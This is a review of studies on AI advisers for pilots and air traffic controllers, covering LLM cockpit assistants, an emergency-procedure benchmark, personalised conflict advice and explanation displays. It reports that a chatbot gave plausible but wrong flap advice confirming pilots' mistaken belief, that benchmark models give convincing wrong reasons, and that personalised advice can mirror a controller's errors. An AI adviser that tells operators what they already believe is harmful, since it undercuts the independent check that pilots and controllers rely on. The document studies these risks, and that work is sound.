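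Several pilots proposed a compromise in which the system shows its recommendation only after the pilot has chosen an airport. One compared this to good teamwork between a captain and a first officer. If the captain names an airport first, the first officer may simply agree, and the crew loses an independent check, so this pilot waits for the other to speak first. When a diversion is not urgent, the system could then challenge the pilot's choice without having influenced it. In a medical emergency, however, the pilot would have to make the first choice without the system's help, when there is the least time.

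## What happens when the cockpit adviser is a language model?

Diversion apps like the one Zhang and colleagues tested rank airports by criteria that designers chose in advance. A pilot facing an unfamiliar warning may have a question that no designer foresaw, and a large language model can answer it in ordinary words. Such models, which underlie chatbots like ChatGPT, have learned from a vast amount of text to continue a passage with words that are likely to follow. According to Aviation Week's *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*, Airbus signed an agreement with the French company Mistral AI in May 2026, and helping pilots is among the first uses Airbus has in mind.

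### From flight data to advice

*LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connects GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to a simulated Airbus A320neo. The tool stays in the background until a warning sounds or the pilot asks for help. It then sends the flight data and the aircraft's warning messages to a server, which searches the aircraft's manuals for relevant passages and looks up runways and weather at nearby airports. The server passes all of this to GPT-4o with an instruction to be brief. GPT-4o's advice appears in a window in the cockpit, where the pilot can type further questions. Other prototypes speak the advice aloud, and some adapt it to the pilot's measured mental load.

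Engineers call the search step retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Beforehand, software cuts the manuals into short, overlapping pieces and converts each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings have similar numbers. When the pilot asks a question, the software converts it the same way and adds the 10 closest pieces to the prompt. The model then has text about this particular aircraft to work from, but it still writes the answer itself.

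| Step | How an error can enter |
|---|---|
| Flight data | A sensor is wrong, or a fact such as a closed runway is missing |
| Manual search | The search finds the wrong passage, or cuts off an exception |
| Writing | The model misreads the passage, or fills a gap with what is usual on other aircraft |
| Delivery | The text is too long to read in time, or a radio call drowns out the speech |

The search of the manual can miss a small but important detail. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes a step from the Cessna 172 handbook that tells a pilot with an electrical fault to switch off part of the avionics, unless the aircraft is in cloud. If the search returned the instruction without the exception, the model could advise a pilot in cloud to switch off equipment that the handbook says to keep on.

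A language model can give a convincing reason for a false answer because it produces both in the same way, by choosing words that fit. A display's prediction that two aircraft will pass 5.5 miles apart comes from a calculation that a controller can check against the radar. The model's reason need not come from any calculation. It may be clearly written and true of most aircraft but wrong for the one in question. It may also match what the pilot already believes, because pilots learn the same general rules that are common in the model's training text.

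### Two fatal accidents, recreated

An error of this kind occurred in an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the company Dynamic Object Language Labs. In *A Pilot Study*, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues (2025) had 23 volunteer pilots fly a simulated Beech G36, a single-engine light aircraft, from the mountain airport at Telluride in Colorado. They based the flights on real accidents. The aircraft was at its maximum weight, and at 39°C the air was as thin as it normally is at about 14,000 feet.

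Eleven pilots could consult a chatbot by text or voice. It ran on Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, and could search the aircraft's manual, airport documents and flying videos. The others had LISA, an alerting system that reads the aircraft's instruments, compares the situation with past accident reports and gives short warnings without being asked. LISA combines hand-written rules with machine learning. The pilots knew they had been randomly assigned to one of two systems, but they learned which one only after rating it at the end.

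In the first flight, the engine was losing power from the start. The only sign was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and pilots could pass only by abandoning the takeoff. All 11 pilots with the chatbot took off and crashed, while 80% of the pilots with LISA avoided the accident.

In the second flight, the engine worked. A light wind favoured runway 09, which leads into a canyon, but runway 27 was safer. The pilots also had to take off with the flaps up, as the 419-page handbook requires in these conditions, although most pilots learn the opposite in training aircraft. Then they had to keep up their speed while climbing slowly over the mountains. They had two attempts. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 4 of the 11 with the chatbot.

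Only two pilots used the chatbot on the second flight. Both asked about the flaps. It told them to extend the flaps slightly, as on most training aircraft, and both crashed. The chatbot could search the handbook, which gave the correct setting, but it still gave the wrong answer. Its advice also confirmed what most of the pilots had first assumed, and Arnold and colleagues note that it settled doubts that might otherwise have saved the two who asked.

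The gap between the two groups is too large to be chance. Arnold and colleagues do not state how many pilots flew with LISA, and 80% of the 12 pilots outside the chatbot group is not a whole number. They left out anyone who declined to fly, so the figure may be 8 out of 10. If so, a one-sided Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.0002 for the first flight and 0.003 for the second.

Arnold and colleagues also write that a naive language-model adviser can increase the number of fatal accidents. The experiment could not measure this, because nobody flew without an assistant. Five of the seven pilots in the chatbot group who crashed on the second flight had not used the chatbot on it. If its advice had made no difference, the chance that both users would be among the seven who crashed is

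7/11 × 6/10 ≈ 0.38

so the two crashes are not statistical evidence of an increase. They do show that a false answer can reach a pilot in the middle of a task and that the pilot may act on it.

The comparison also can't show that alerts are better than language models in general. LISA read the engine speed, while the chatbot's instructions described only the aircraft and the route. A pilot who has not noticed a weak engine has no reason to ask about it, so even a perfect chatbot would probably not have helped on the first flight. A language model connected to the instruments, as in LeRAAT, could have warned the pilot without being asked. The test also favoured LISA, because its developers built it from accident reports and then tested it on flights modelled on accidents. They did not test what pilots do when it gives a false alarm. They also have a commercial interest in LISA. Scientia's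 *Artificial Intelligence in the Cockpit* (2025) reports that they plan to turn it into a line of products called "First Officer".

### Trials with three and four pilots

Schlichting and colleagues asked three professional pilots to try LeRAAT in two emergencies. In the first, the fuel in the two wings became uneven on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. LeRAAT identified a possible leak and listed airports for a diversion. In the second, two hydraulic pumps failed just before landing at Seattle in bad weather. LeRAAT advised landing because more systems might fail if the plane stayed in the air.

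All three pilots liked how the model assessed nearby airports and gave reasons. They wanted to speak to it instead of typing, and they wanted it to include runway directions and official notices, which can report closed runways. The researchers noticed that pilots who followed its advice dealt with the emergency faster than those who did not. With only three pilots, this is anecdotal. Speed is also an advantage only if the advice is right, and the trial did not include wrong advice.

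Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, studied an assistant for a pilot whose colleague has become incapacitated. The assistant was a script, not a language model. It worked through a fixed checklist for shutting down an overheating engine and played recorded speech. Before each step it waited 5 to 10 seconds so that the pilot could stop it. Four pilots with an average of 5,475 flight hours tried it with different combinations of coloured text, speech and moving throttle levers, and gave their opinions in interviews. In some runs the pilot watched the system work, and in others returned to the cockpit after it had acted.

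The pilots appreciated having less to do, but found the system hard to check. One said that working out what the computer was doing took so much attention that he could no longer fly properly. He also worried that it might shut down the wrong engine, since there was no second pilot to confirm the switch. The system's speech risked masking radio calls, so the pilots wanted it only for important events. The script also reduced power on the failing engine without first raising it on the good one, so the aircraft began to lose height. These problems would also affect a language model that made no factual errors, because they come from the timing and delivery of the help.

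Samples this small can reveal common problems but often miss rare ones. If a flaw affects 40% of pilots, the chance that at least one of four will encounter it is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%. If it affects 5%, the chance is only 19%. Small samples also provide little evidence that a system is safe. If three pilots use an adviser and none makes a serious mistake, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The four pilots in the checklist study had also advised on its design, so their views are not an independent test of it.

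Beach (2026), in *Stanford researchers and Air Force partner to test AI copilots*, reports on a larger trial in a real aircraft. In it, 24 pilots from the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew a Learjet 25 through two scenarios with and without an assistant on an iPad. The assistant comes from the same Stanford laboratory as LeRAAT and also searches manuals, but Beach does not name its language model. The researchers measured workload, decisions and how well pilots diagnosed faults, and were still analysing the results in January 2026.

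### Do better models solve the problem?

Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o are from 2024, and their error rates do not describe current models. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 models from 2026 on 73 emergencies in a Cessna 172 and a twin-engine Piper Seminole. No pilots took part. The models read the instruments and set the switches through software commands, while an imaginary captain flew the aircraft. They had no emergency checklists and relied on what they had learned in training. A run counted as a success only if every required setting was correct at the end and the model had broken no safety rule.

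OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did best, succeeding fully in 72.6% of runs, while the weakest model did so in 12.3%. Most failures were incomplete procedures, and GPT-5.6 Sol broke a safety rule in only 2.7% of runs. But each model tried every emergency three times, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded all three times in only 53.4% of them. A pilot who has seen such a model handle an engine failure correctly can't be sure it will do so again, whereas ACAS X always gives the same advice for the same inputs. Stronger models have come out since this test.

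Knowledge of aviation was a poor predictor of performance. Six of the models also took a 1,200-question multiple-choice test. Two of them scored about the same, but one succeeded in the cockpit more than twice as often as the other.

The better models mostly stopped forgetting steps, but they gave mistaken reasons almost as often as the weaker ones. Yuan and colleagues could read the reasoning of four models and checked it for a stated reason behind each missed goal or broken rule. The weakest model made 690 such errors and gave a reason for 164 of them (24%), while the strongest made 231 and gave a reason for 117 (51%). As models improve, a larger share of their remaining errors may come with a stated reason.

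Several models gave the same wrong reasons. When a Piper engine was on fire, three of the four closed the cowl flap, which lets air flow past the engine, to starve the fire of oxygen, but the handbook says to open it. During an electrical fire in the Cessna, all four at times opened the air vents to clear the smoke while the fire warning was still on. The handbook says to wait until the fire is out. Like the flap advice at Telluride, these reasons make sense in general but contradict the aircraft's handbook.

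This type of error also seems slower to disappear. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 40% of runs on the 20 emergencies from the groups where such reasons were common, compared with 80% on another 20 that the weakest models had found equally hard. Including the right handbook page in the prompt might remove many of these errors, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this.

A separate objection is that people may check a better model less. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that users who see high average accuracy start to accept each answer at face value, so the remaining errors do more harm. Whether this cancels out the improvement depends on how many errors remain and how many of them pilots catch. Suppose an adviser is wrong in 100 of 1,000 emergencies and pilots catch 60 of the errors, so 40 get through. If a better model is wrong in 50 but pilots catch only 5, 45 get through, slightly more than before.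 If the model is wrong in only 20, fewer than 40 get through even if pilots never check. The objection is strongest for models that are good enough for pilots to trust but still make mistakes fairly often.

Some evidence suggests that people become less careful when they have AI advice. The airline pilots in the study by Sadler and colleagues looked at fewer weather reports once they could see the planner's estimate of success. Outside aviation, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes an experiment with questions on which the AI was usually wrong. People with its advice admitted ignorance less often than people without it, felt more confident and, when nothing was at stake, gave fewer correct answers. Rewarding accuracy made them consult the AI less and overrule it more, which suggests that pilots, who have a great deal at stake, might be more careful.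 In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right, but did not significantly improve it when the model was wrong.

These results show that people often miss a model's errors, but they don't show whether pilots check less as a model improves. To test that, researchers would have to give similar pilots advisers with different error rates and record what they look up. The question matters because pilots may keep using a model that seems helpful and so encounter more of its errors. In the Telluride experiment, nine of the 11 pilots stopped using the chatbot after the first flight, so they never saw its false advice about the flaps. If it had been more helpful at first, more of them might have kept using it and seen that advice.

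### Safeguards and the evidence for them

One proposal is to have the adviser quote the manual instead of rewording it. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026), a paper on a search tool for Cessna 172 maintenance manuals, cites a 2025 method that extracts exact text to reduce made-up content in answers about aircraft maintenance. Exact quotation prevents invented wording, and at Telluride it could have shown the pilot the correct flap setting. But the search can still pick the wrong passage or omit an exception, and an exact quotation of the wrong procedure may be more persuasive than a loose summary. None of the cockpit trials described here compared quotation with rewording.

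The best results with pilots come from LISA, which limits the adviser to short alerts. An alert is quick to read, and the pilot doesn't need to know what to ask. However, alerts can only cover dangers that developers anticipated or that appear in accident records. False alarms could also teach pilots to ignore the alerts, an effect the experiment did not measure.

An experiment outside aviation supports showing sources. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three ways to help people check an AI's answers: the source document, the most relevant passages from it, or an explanation written by a language model. People missed more errors with the written explanation. They did not rate the explanation as more trustworthy than the documents, but they put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. For answers that combined several pieces of information, accuracy was highest with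 the full document. Similarly, an earlier study cited in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when its answer was wrong.

For a pilot, this favours a link to the manual page over a paragraph of reasons, at least when there is time to read the page. AviationPros' *Turning Data Into Decisions* adds that cockpit tools should show how old their data is and flag missing or contradictory data. That would help with closed runways and outdated weather, but the article does not test this.

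Developers most often mention the pilot's final decision as a safeguard. Schlichting and colleagues list it for LeRAAT, along with restricted prompts. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, quotes the company Kairós promising the same for FOR-DEC AI, an assistant meant to let crews trace its reasoning. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chose FOR-DEC AI as one of ten finalists in a competition in September 2026, while the agency's first proposed rules for AI were still under review. Both pilots who received the false flap advice also had the final decision, but to reject the advice they would have needed the right page of the handbook and time to read it before takeoff.

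## What makes air traffic controllers accept or reject advice on conflicts?

An air traffic controller can check a recommendation more easily than a pilot using a chatbot can, because the controller's radar screen already shows most of the facts the recommendation is based on.

An en-route controller manages a block of airspace called a sector, where any two aircraft must stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. The controller looks for conflicts several minutes ahead and solves them by telling pilots to turn, change level or change speed, while trying to give few instructions and cause little delay. Most conflicts have several safe solutions, so a controller who rejects a recommendation may choose another that is just as safe and lose only the time spent choosing it. This makes acceptance rates a poor measure of whether controllers rely on the advice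 appropriately.

Controllers already use software that predicts conflicts. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and held discussions with 12 of them. One recalled a tool that showed many potential conflicts for a climbing aircraft. At least half were never conflicts, so controllers had to become good at weeding out the false ones. Another thought a tool was right about 90% of the time and took extra care in situations that had caused trouble before. Colleagues on the same shift also swap tips about what each tool does well.

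*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), a later paper from the same research, adds that controllers are trained never to rely on tools alone. When in doubt, they compare one tool with another. They have learned from experience where each tool goes wrong, and they would have to learn this again for a new AI adviser.

### Advice in the controller's own style

When two aircraft approach each other at right angles, a controller can turn either one behind the other, turn one in front, or turn both slightly. Software may choose the shortest route, while the controller may prefer a solution that needs no further watching. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes an earlier tool, CORA, that gave controllers a ranked list of solutions. In trials, controllers spent a lot of time searching the list for one they liked.

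Westin argues that controllers would accept advice more readily if it resembled what they would have done. This resemblance is called strategic conformance, the degree to which a system's solution and apparent reasoning match the controller's own.

The first experiment on this idea used no AI. Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, a few of them still trainees, solved a series of conflicts by hand. Each conflict appeared four times, rotated and with different waypoint names so that nobody would recognise it. Two weeks later, the controllers saw the same conflicts again, now with recommendations that supposedly came from a computer. Half were replays of the controller's own earlier solution, and half were a different solution from a colleague that also worked.

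Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues', a significant difference (p = 0.005). They also responded faster to their own, taking 4.9 seconds on average compared with 5.9 for their colleagues'. They said afterwards that they had not recognised the replays.

The amount of traffic affected acceptance as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of recommendations in heavy traffic and 57.0% in light traffic, perhaps because heavy traffic left them less time to evaluate each one. Accepting more recommendations did no harm in the experiment, where every recommendation solved the conflict and the controllers knew it. In real work, controllers who are short of time could accept a bad recommendation.

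The controllers also rejected 64 of the 256 replays of their own solutions. Westin reports three further studies that looked for the reason:

- Five controllers received advice that supposedly came either from a colleague or from software. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but their decisions in the simulator showed no such preference.
- Nine trainees used two versions of a solution-space display. They understood one version better, but it also led them to solve more conflicts by changing speed, so their earlier solutions no longer matched what they would now do.
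- An analysis of the recorded solutions found that controllers usually kept to the same overall plan, such as which aircraft should pass behind, but varied the direction and size of the turn. They also disagreed with each other about the best plan.

The inconsistency in the third study is probably the main explanation. A system that copies a controller's last turn to the exact degree copies details that the controller changes from day to day. A group of five is too small to rule out some bias against machines as well.

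### MAHALO: personal, average and optimised advice

A replay only works for a conflict that the controller has already solved. The EU-funded project MAHALO tried to build a system that could learn from controllers and give matching advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues describe the project's two simulations, one in Italy and one in Sweden, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Of the 34 controllers who took part, they analysed the results of 18 in Italy, who averaged 21.3 years of experience, and 14 in Sweden, who averaged 16.5 years.

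Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand, six different ones six times each. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised a system that handled the routine traffic and recommended a turn for each conflict. There were three kinds of recommendation:

- **Group-average advice** came from a neural network that had learned from many controllers' solutions.
- **Optimised advice** came from software that ignored the controllers' habits and tried to keep aircraft apart with the smallest change of route.
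- **Personal advice** was meant to come from a separate network for each controller. The researchers had too little data to train these networks, so they looked for consistent patterns in each person's solutions and built the personal models from those.

The advice appeared as only a line showing the new heading, as that line with a solution-space display, or as the line with both the display and a text explanation. The text included the system's target miss distance. Each controller saw all nine combinations in each of two conflicts, for a total of 18 runs. They could accept the advice, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude instead. Controllers in Sweden could also reject the advice and move the other aircraft. After each decision, controllers rated how far they agreed with the advice, how similar it was to their own solution and how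 well they understood it.

| Conflict | Miss distance in the optimised advice | Which advice controllers agreed with more |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, first | 6.6 miles | Optimised, over personal and group-average |
| Italy, second | 7.7 miles | No overall difference |
| Sweden, first | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised, over group-average |
| Sweden, second | 10.5 miles | Personal and group-average, over optimised |

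In Sweden, controllers generally accepted personal advice unchanged. In the first Italian conflict, however, controllers preferred the optimised advice. They changed its miss distance by 0.54 miles on average, compared with 1.62 miles for the personal advice, and rated it as closer to what they would have done.

The personal models may have captured each controller's style poorly. Each was based on six solutions per conflict, and most controllers had varied in which aircraft they turned and in which direction. In the three conflicts where the ratings differed, controllers agreed most with the advice they found most like their own solutions. This fits the theory of strategic conformance, but controllers gave both ratings at the same time, and people who like a solution may judge it to be more like their own.

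Westin and colleagues conclude that personalisation makes advice more acceptable. The Shannon replays support this better than MAHALO does, because they replayed each controller's own real decisions. MAHALO also shows that building a working personalised system is hard, since even 36 solved conflicts per controller were not enough to train one.

### Why the separation margin mattered

The optimised advice came early in Italy and aimed for a fairly tight miss distance, while in Sweden it came later and aimed for more than twice the legal minimum of 5 miles. Any distance above that minimum is a buffer against wind or a slow response from the pilot, but a larger buffer needs a larger turn and a longer route.

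The sideways speed aircraft need rises quickly as the distance between them at passing increases. The two aircraft from the earlier example, closing at 480 knots, need a sideways speed of 49 knots to the right to pass 5 miles apart, about 100 knots for 7 miles, and about 185 knots for 10 miles. No rule sets the right buffer, so controllers develop their own preferences.

The controllers' usual margins fell into two clusters, so Westin and colleagues split each national group in half by how close each person's margin was to the one in the optimised advice. In the second Italian conflict, when the text was on the screen, the half with closer margins changed the miss distance by a median of 0 miles and the other half by 2.57. In the second Swedish conflict, both halves reduced the distance, by medians of 1.05 and 3.24 miles respectively.

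Each of these groups had only seven or nine people. Comparing them on seven measures, across four conflicts and three displays, took 84 tests. About four would be significant by chance, but eleven were, and in ten of those the controllers with the closer margin responded more favourably. The overall pattern is therefore probably real, although any single result could be due to chance.

The margin also helps explain the effect of transparency. The type of display had no significant overall effect, though acceptance and agreement tended to be slightly lower when controllers saw more information. In the second Italian conflict, the effect depended on the kind of advice (p = 0.011). As the display showed more information, agreement rose for group-average advice and fell for personal and optimised advice.

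The diagram and the text made it easier for controllers to compare the system's miss distance with the one they would have chosen. When controllers saw only a line in the first Italian conflict, those whose usual margin was further from the optimised one agreed with the advice more than their colleagues did. When they saw the text, they agreed less than their colleagues, though this second difference was not significant. Some of them may have stopped liking the advice once they could see its target miss distance.

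Westin and colleagues argue that transparency should help people decide whether a solution suits the situation, even if they then reject more solutions. This is a sensible aim, but the researchers did not deliberately include any unsafe recommendations. Controllers who used the extra information were mostly replacing one safe margin with another, so the experiment cannot show whether the same information would help them notice a dangerous one.

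The project's guidelines in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) go further, concluding that the greatest benefit comes from highly personal advice with little explanation, and that transparency is unnecessary as long as the system is doing the right thing. But controllers need some way to tell whether it is, because advice can resemble their own plan and still be wrong.

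### Watching two agents at work

MAHALO's displays explained one turn at a time. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic control company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, is developing software agents that can control a whole sector. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes the project's tests of its agents against the standards for trainee controllers.

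Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked controllers to watch two of these agents in a simulated sector and think aloud. Hawk follows rules and decides on one instruction at a time. Falcon uses optimisation to jointly plan the routes of an aircraft and all others that affect it. For both agents, the display listed recent instructions and marked the "relevant aircraft", those that limited what the agent could safely do with the selected one. For Falcon, it also drew the planned routes.

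The marks helped controllers work out why an agent was making a mistake. Hawk treated one aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it. The controllers pointed out that the faster aircraft was catching up at only 12 knots, or one mile every five minutes, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own route. The controllers could see that this was unnecessary but could not explain why Hawk did it.

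Falcon's display contained more information than Hawk's. Controllers valued seeing a complete plan for each aircraft but found the display harder to interpret. One said that Hawk immediately showed which aircraft mattered, while Falcon also showed its plans for all the other flights, which was "a lot to interpret".

Seeing an agent's reasoning sometimes lowered controllers' trust. One controller described a growing negativity towards an agent that twice failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Lower trust is appropriate if the agent keeps making the same mistake. But Procter and colleagues also found that controllers may distrust an agent whose behaviour is safe and easy to follow if it falls short of their idea of good controlling. For instance, Hawk's extra headings were more untidy than dangerous.

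These findings are preliminary. Procter and colleagues do not state how many controllers took part. They also did not show the same traffic without the marks, so controllers might have spotted some of the errors from the radar picture alone. The controllers only watched the agents, so their comments show what they thought of the decisions but not which ones they would have overruled during a busy shift.

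### Accepting a solution they disagree with

The Spanish controllers in another EU-funded project, TAPAS, were more willing to accept unfamiliar solutions. In *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*, Valle, Lema and colleagues describe a three-day simulation of two busy sectors above Madrid. It used recorded traffic from 2019, the control system Spanish controllers normally use, and a person acting as the pilots. The AI looked for conflicts up to 10 minutes ahead and ranked possible instructions. A table showed which aircraft were involved, how much time remained and how close they would come.

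Controllers did not always agree with the ranking of solutions, but they tended to accept a solution if it solved the conflict, even when they would have chosen another. They wanted to see one solution by default, with the option to see more. They also expected solutions to follow basic practice, for example by sending an aircraft down if it was due to descend anyway.

Most said that more explanation would not have improved their understanding, because they often had little time and could already judge the situation from experience. They cared more about whether the system was reliable and what effect its solution would have. In a separate exercise on planning traffic a day ahead, staff compared the AI with an existing EUROCONTROL algorithm that allocates delays, which they trust because it solves the problem, even though they cannot see how it works.

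The MAHALO controllers changed many recommendations that would have worked, whereas those in TAPAS often left recommendations unchanged. The difference may be due to the task. MAHALO let controllers adjust a heading with a few clicks and paused the simulation after each decision, while in TAPAS they had to keep up with continuous traffic and radio calls. The higher acceptance in heavy traffic at Shannon is consistent with this explanation. TAPAS controllers may also have been more polite about the system in interviews than they would be at work, since Valle and colleagues relied on questionnaires, discussions and observation instead of acceptance rates.

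In some TAPAS runs, the system carried out its own solutions while the controller monitored it, and then malfunctioned. The controllers noticed every time and took over. Valle and colleagues had expected this from well-trained staff. A malfunctioning system is also probably easier to notice than a single plausible but bad instruction.

The controllers doubted that they could keep monitoring for years, because they thought someone who only monitors would gradually lose the skill to take over. Procter and Rouncefield raise the same concern about agents that run a sector under supervision, and note that UK controllers must already spend at least 14 hours a month controlling traffic to stay qualified. If the agent only makes recommendations, the controller does more of the work and so gets more practice.

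### Does matching advice only repeat mistakes?

Giving controllers advice that resembles their own decisions has a serious drawback. A system that assesses conflicts the way the controller does will miss what the controller misses, and its matching advice will look like confirmation, as the chatbot's flap advice did at Telluride.

Suppose a controller's first plan contains a mistake in 20 of every 1,000 conflicts. A system that copies the controller perfectly repeats all 20 mistakes. An independent system might be right in 18 of those cases, and if the controller then switches to its advice half the time, it prevents 9 mistakes. It will also disagree with the controller in many of the other 980 conflicts. If it does so in 400, and each disagreement takes an extra second, as at Shannon, these disagreements add less than seven minutes in total.

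The greater danger is that controllers get tired of disagreeing with the system and stop considering its advice. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) report that controllers rejected some valid solutions only because they did not match the controllers' own strategy. An independent system cannot prevent mistakes if controllers reject its correct advice for the same reason.

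Westin replies that a system should copy a controller's style without copying every decision. Designers could keep sound habits and leave out poor ones. Sound habits include turning the slower aircraft behind the faster one, and acting earlier and with larger margins when traffic is heavy. The system would also apply these habits more consistently than a person does, so a controller who forgets a usual precaution would see a recommendation that includes it. But if the designers failed to recognise a bad habit, the system would learn it too.

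It is better to use the model of the controller to decide when an explanation is needed. The MAHALO guidelines recommend that a system first look for the best solution, then adjust it to the controller's preferences where this is safe, and explain the result if it still differs from what the controller would do. The separation margin is the obvious thing to adjust, because controllers care about it and many values are safe. To explain why its solution is better, the system needs a prediction of what the controller would have done, so the same model that produces matching advice could also support a second opinion.

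An AI agent can propose solutions familiar to controllers and still check their safety independently. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) describe Mallard, another Bluebird agent, which chooses from strategies that expert controllers use. They took this approach partly because optimised routes can look erratic to controllers and are hard to put into standard radio phrases. Before Mallard gives an instruction, it simulates the traffic up to an hour ahead, with varied winds and slow pilot responses, and checks that the aircraft would stay apart if radio contact failed for 15 minutes. If the solution causes a new conflict with a third aircraft, Mallard tries another. In early walkthroughs with UK controllers, its behaviour matched expert reasoning, but so far it has only handled simplified traffic on fixed routes, which make the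 problem easier.

These designs answer the objection in principle, but no experiment has yet tested whether they do so in practice. At Shannon, the matching advice was always safe, and MAHALO included no deliberate errors. Westin acknowledges that matching advice could raise acceptance and trust regardless of its quality. To measure that risk, an experiment would need to give controllers a recommendation that follows their usual plan but leads into a third aircraft, and compare their responses with those to equally dangerous advice in an unfamiliar style. If controllers missed the error more often when the advice matched their own style, personalisation would be increasing overreliance as well as acceptance.

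## Do explanations add to workload or relieve it?

An explanation takes time and attention to read, which should add to workload. It can also save some effort for an operator who wants to check a recommendation, because the operator would otherwise have to work out the reasons for it alone. Whether workload rises or falls overall depends on how often the operator would have checked recommendations without an explanation.

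Suppose an explanation takes 3 seconds to read, and working out the same reasons without it takes 15. Reading the explanations for ten recommendations then takes 30 seconds. A controller who would otherwise have checked the reasons for five of them saves 75 seconds of thinking, but one who would have checked only one saves 15 seconds, which is less than the reading time, so the workload goes up. With these invented figures, explanations save effort only for a controller who would have checked more than a fifth of the recommendations.

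### A heatmap of the solutions a program tried

The most detailed measurements come from ARTIMATION, an EU-funded project on explaining AI to air traffic controllers. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 21 people at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. Eleven were experts, mostly instructors, with an average of 15 years' operational experience, and ten were students near the end of their training.

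The software solved conflicts with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. Each candidate solution was a set of routes for the aircraft involved. The software scored it by how long any conflict lasted, how long the routes were and how many turns the controller would have to order. It kept mostly the best candidates, combined and altered them, and scored the results again. After many rounds, it recommended the best solution it had found.

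The plain display showed the recommended routes, the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heatmap added the other routes the program had tried. Green areas marked route changes that kept aircraft more than 7 nautical miles apart, and red areas marked changes that did not. A controller could see whether a left turn would also work, or how long an instruction could wait. The heatmap resembles a solution-space display, except that its colours cover only what the program tried.

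The plain display also gave some explanation, since it showed the miss distance, which is often the first thing a controller wants to check. The experiment therefore compared a display with a little information to one with a lot.

### The EEG workload index

Participants wore a headset with eight electrodes. The researchers calculated workload from two brain rhythms:

workload index = theta power at the front of the head ÷ alpha power towards the back

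As mental work gets harder, theta, a slow rhythm, tends to strengthen at the front of the head, and alpha, a somewhat faster one, tends to weaken towards the back. Both changes raise the index. Because the rhythms differ between people, the researchers first recorded each participant for a minute with eyes closed to find the frequency at which that person's alpha was strongest. For someone with a peak at 10 cycles per second, theta runs from 4 to 8 and alpha from 8 to 12.

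The ratio can fall because theta power drops or because alpha power rises. If theta is 6 and alpha is 5 (in arbitrary units), the ratio is 1.2. If alpha rises to 6 and theta stays the same, the ratio drops to 1.0. Alpha is strongest at rest, so a lower ratio, like lower skin conductance, may only mean that the controller was relaxing.

### A small effect near the threshold

The index was lower with the heatmap than with the plain display (F(1,19) = 5.22, p = 0.034), and the drop was about the same for experts and students. Cartocci and colleagues also report that participants were more willing to use the system with the heatmap (p = 0.048), but it made no significant difference to how much they thought the tool would improve their work (p = 0.62). The difference in a second EEG measure, which compares the two sides of the forehead as a sign of acceptance, was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

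The F value compares the average difference between the displays with how much that difference varied from person to person. The average drop, calculated from the published figures, was about 0.17 on the index, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.33. The true drop could therefore be close to zero or about twice the observed one.

The choice of display accounted for only 1.6% of all the variation in the index. More than 90% of the variation came from differences between people, which no display could remove. The display accounted for about 22% of the variation within individuals. The average drop in the index was about a quarter of the standard deviation between people, which is small but perhaps not trivial.

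A result this close to the significance threshold is hard to repeat. Even if the true effect were as large as the observed one, another experiment with 21 people would have only about a 58% chance of finding it significant. An 80% chance would take 34 people. The paper also tests four outcomes, and multiplying the p-values by four to correct for this gives 0.14 for workload and 0.19 for willingness to use. This correction is strict for workload, since a reduction was the paper's first hypothesis, but it leaves neither result significant.

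### The same project's earlier reports

ARTIMATION ran its tests in 2022 and published parts of the results before. These reports include a third display, a storyboard that showed the solution step by step, sometimes with a less efficient alternative, and what to do if the controller waited. Hurter, Degas and colleagues (2022), in *Usage of more transparent and explainable conflict resolution algorithm*, give the average ratings of nine experts, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

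| Statement | Plain | Heatmap | Storyboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The solution was easy to understand (easy conflicts) | 4.56 | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| The solution was easy to understand (hard conflicts) | 3.89 | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| I understand why it was generated (easy conflicts) | 4.33 | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| I understand why it was generated (hard conflicts) | 3.44 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| I felt confident using the tool | 2.89 | 3.22 | 3.11 |
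| I would like to use this tool in the future | 3.22 | 2.33 | 2.78 |

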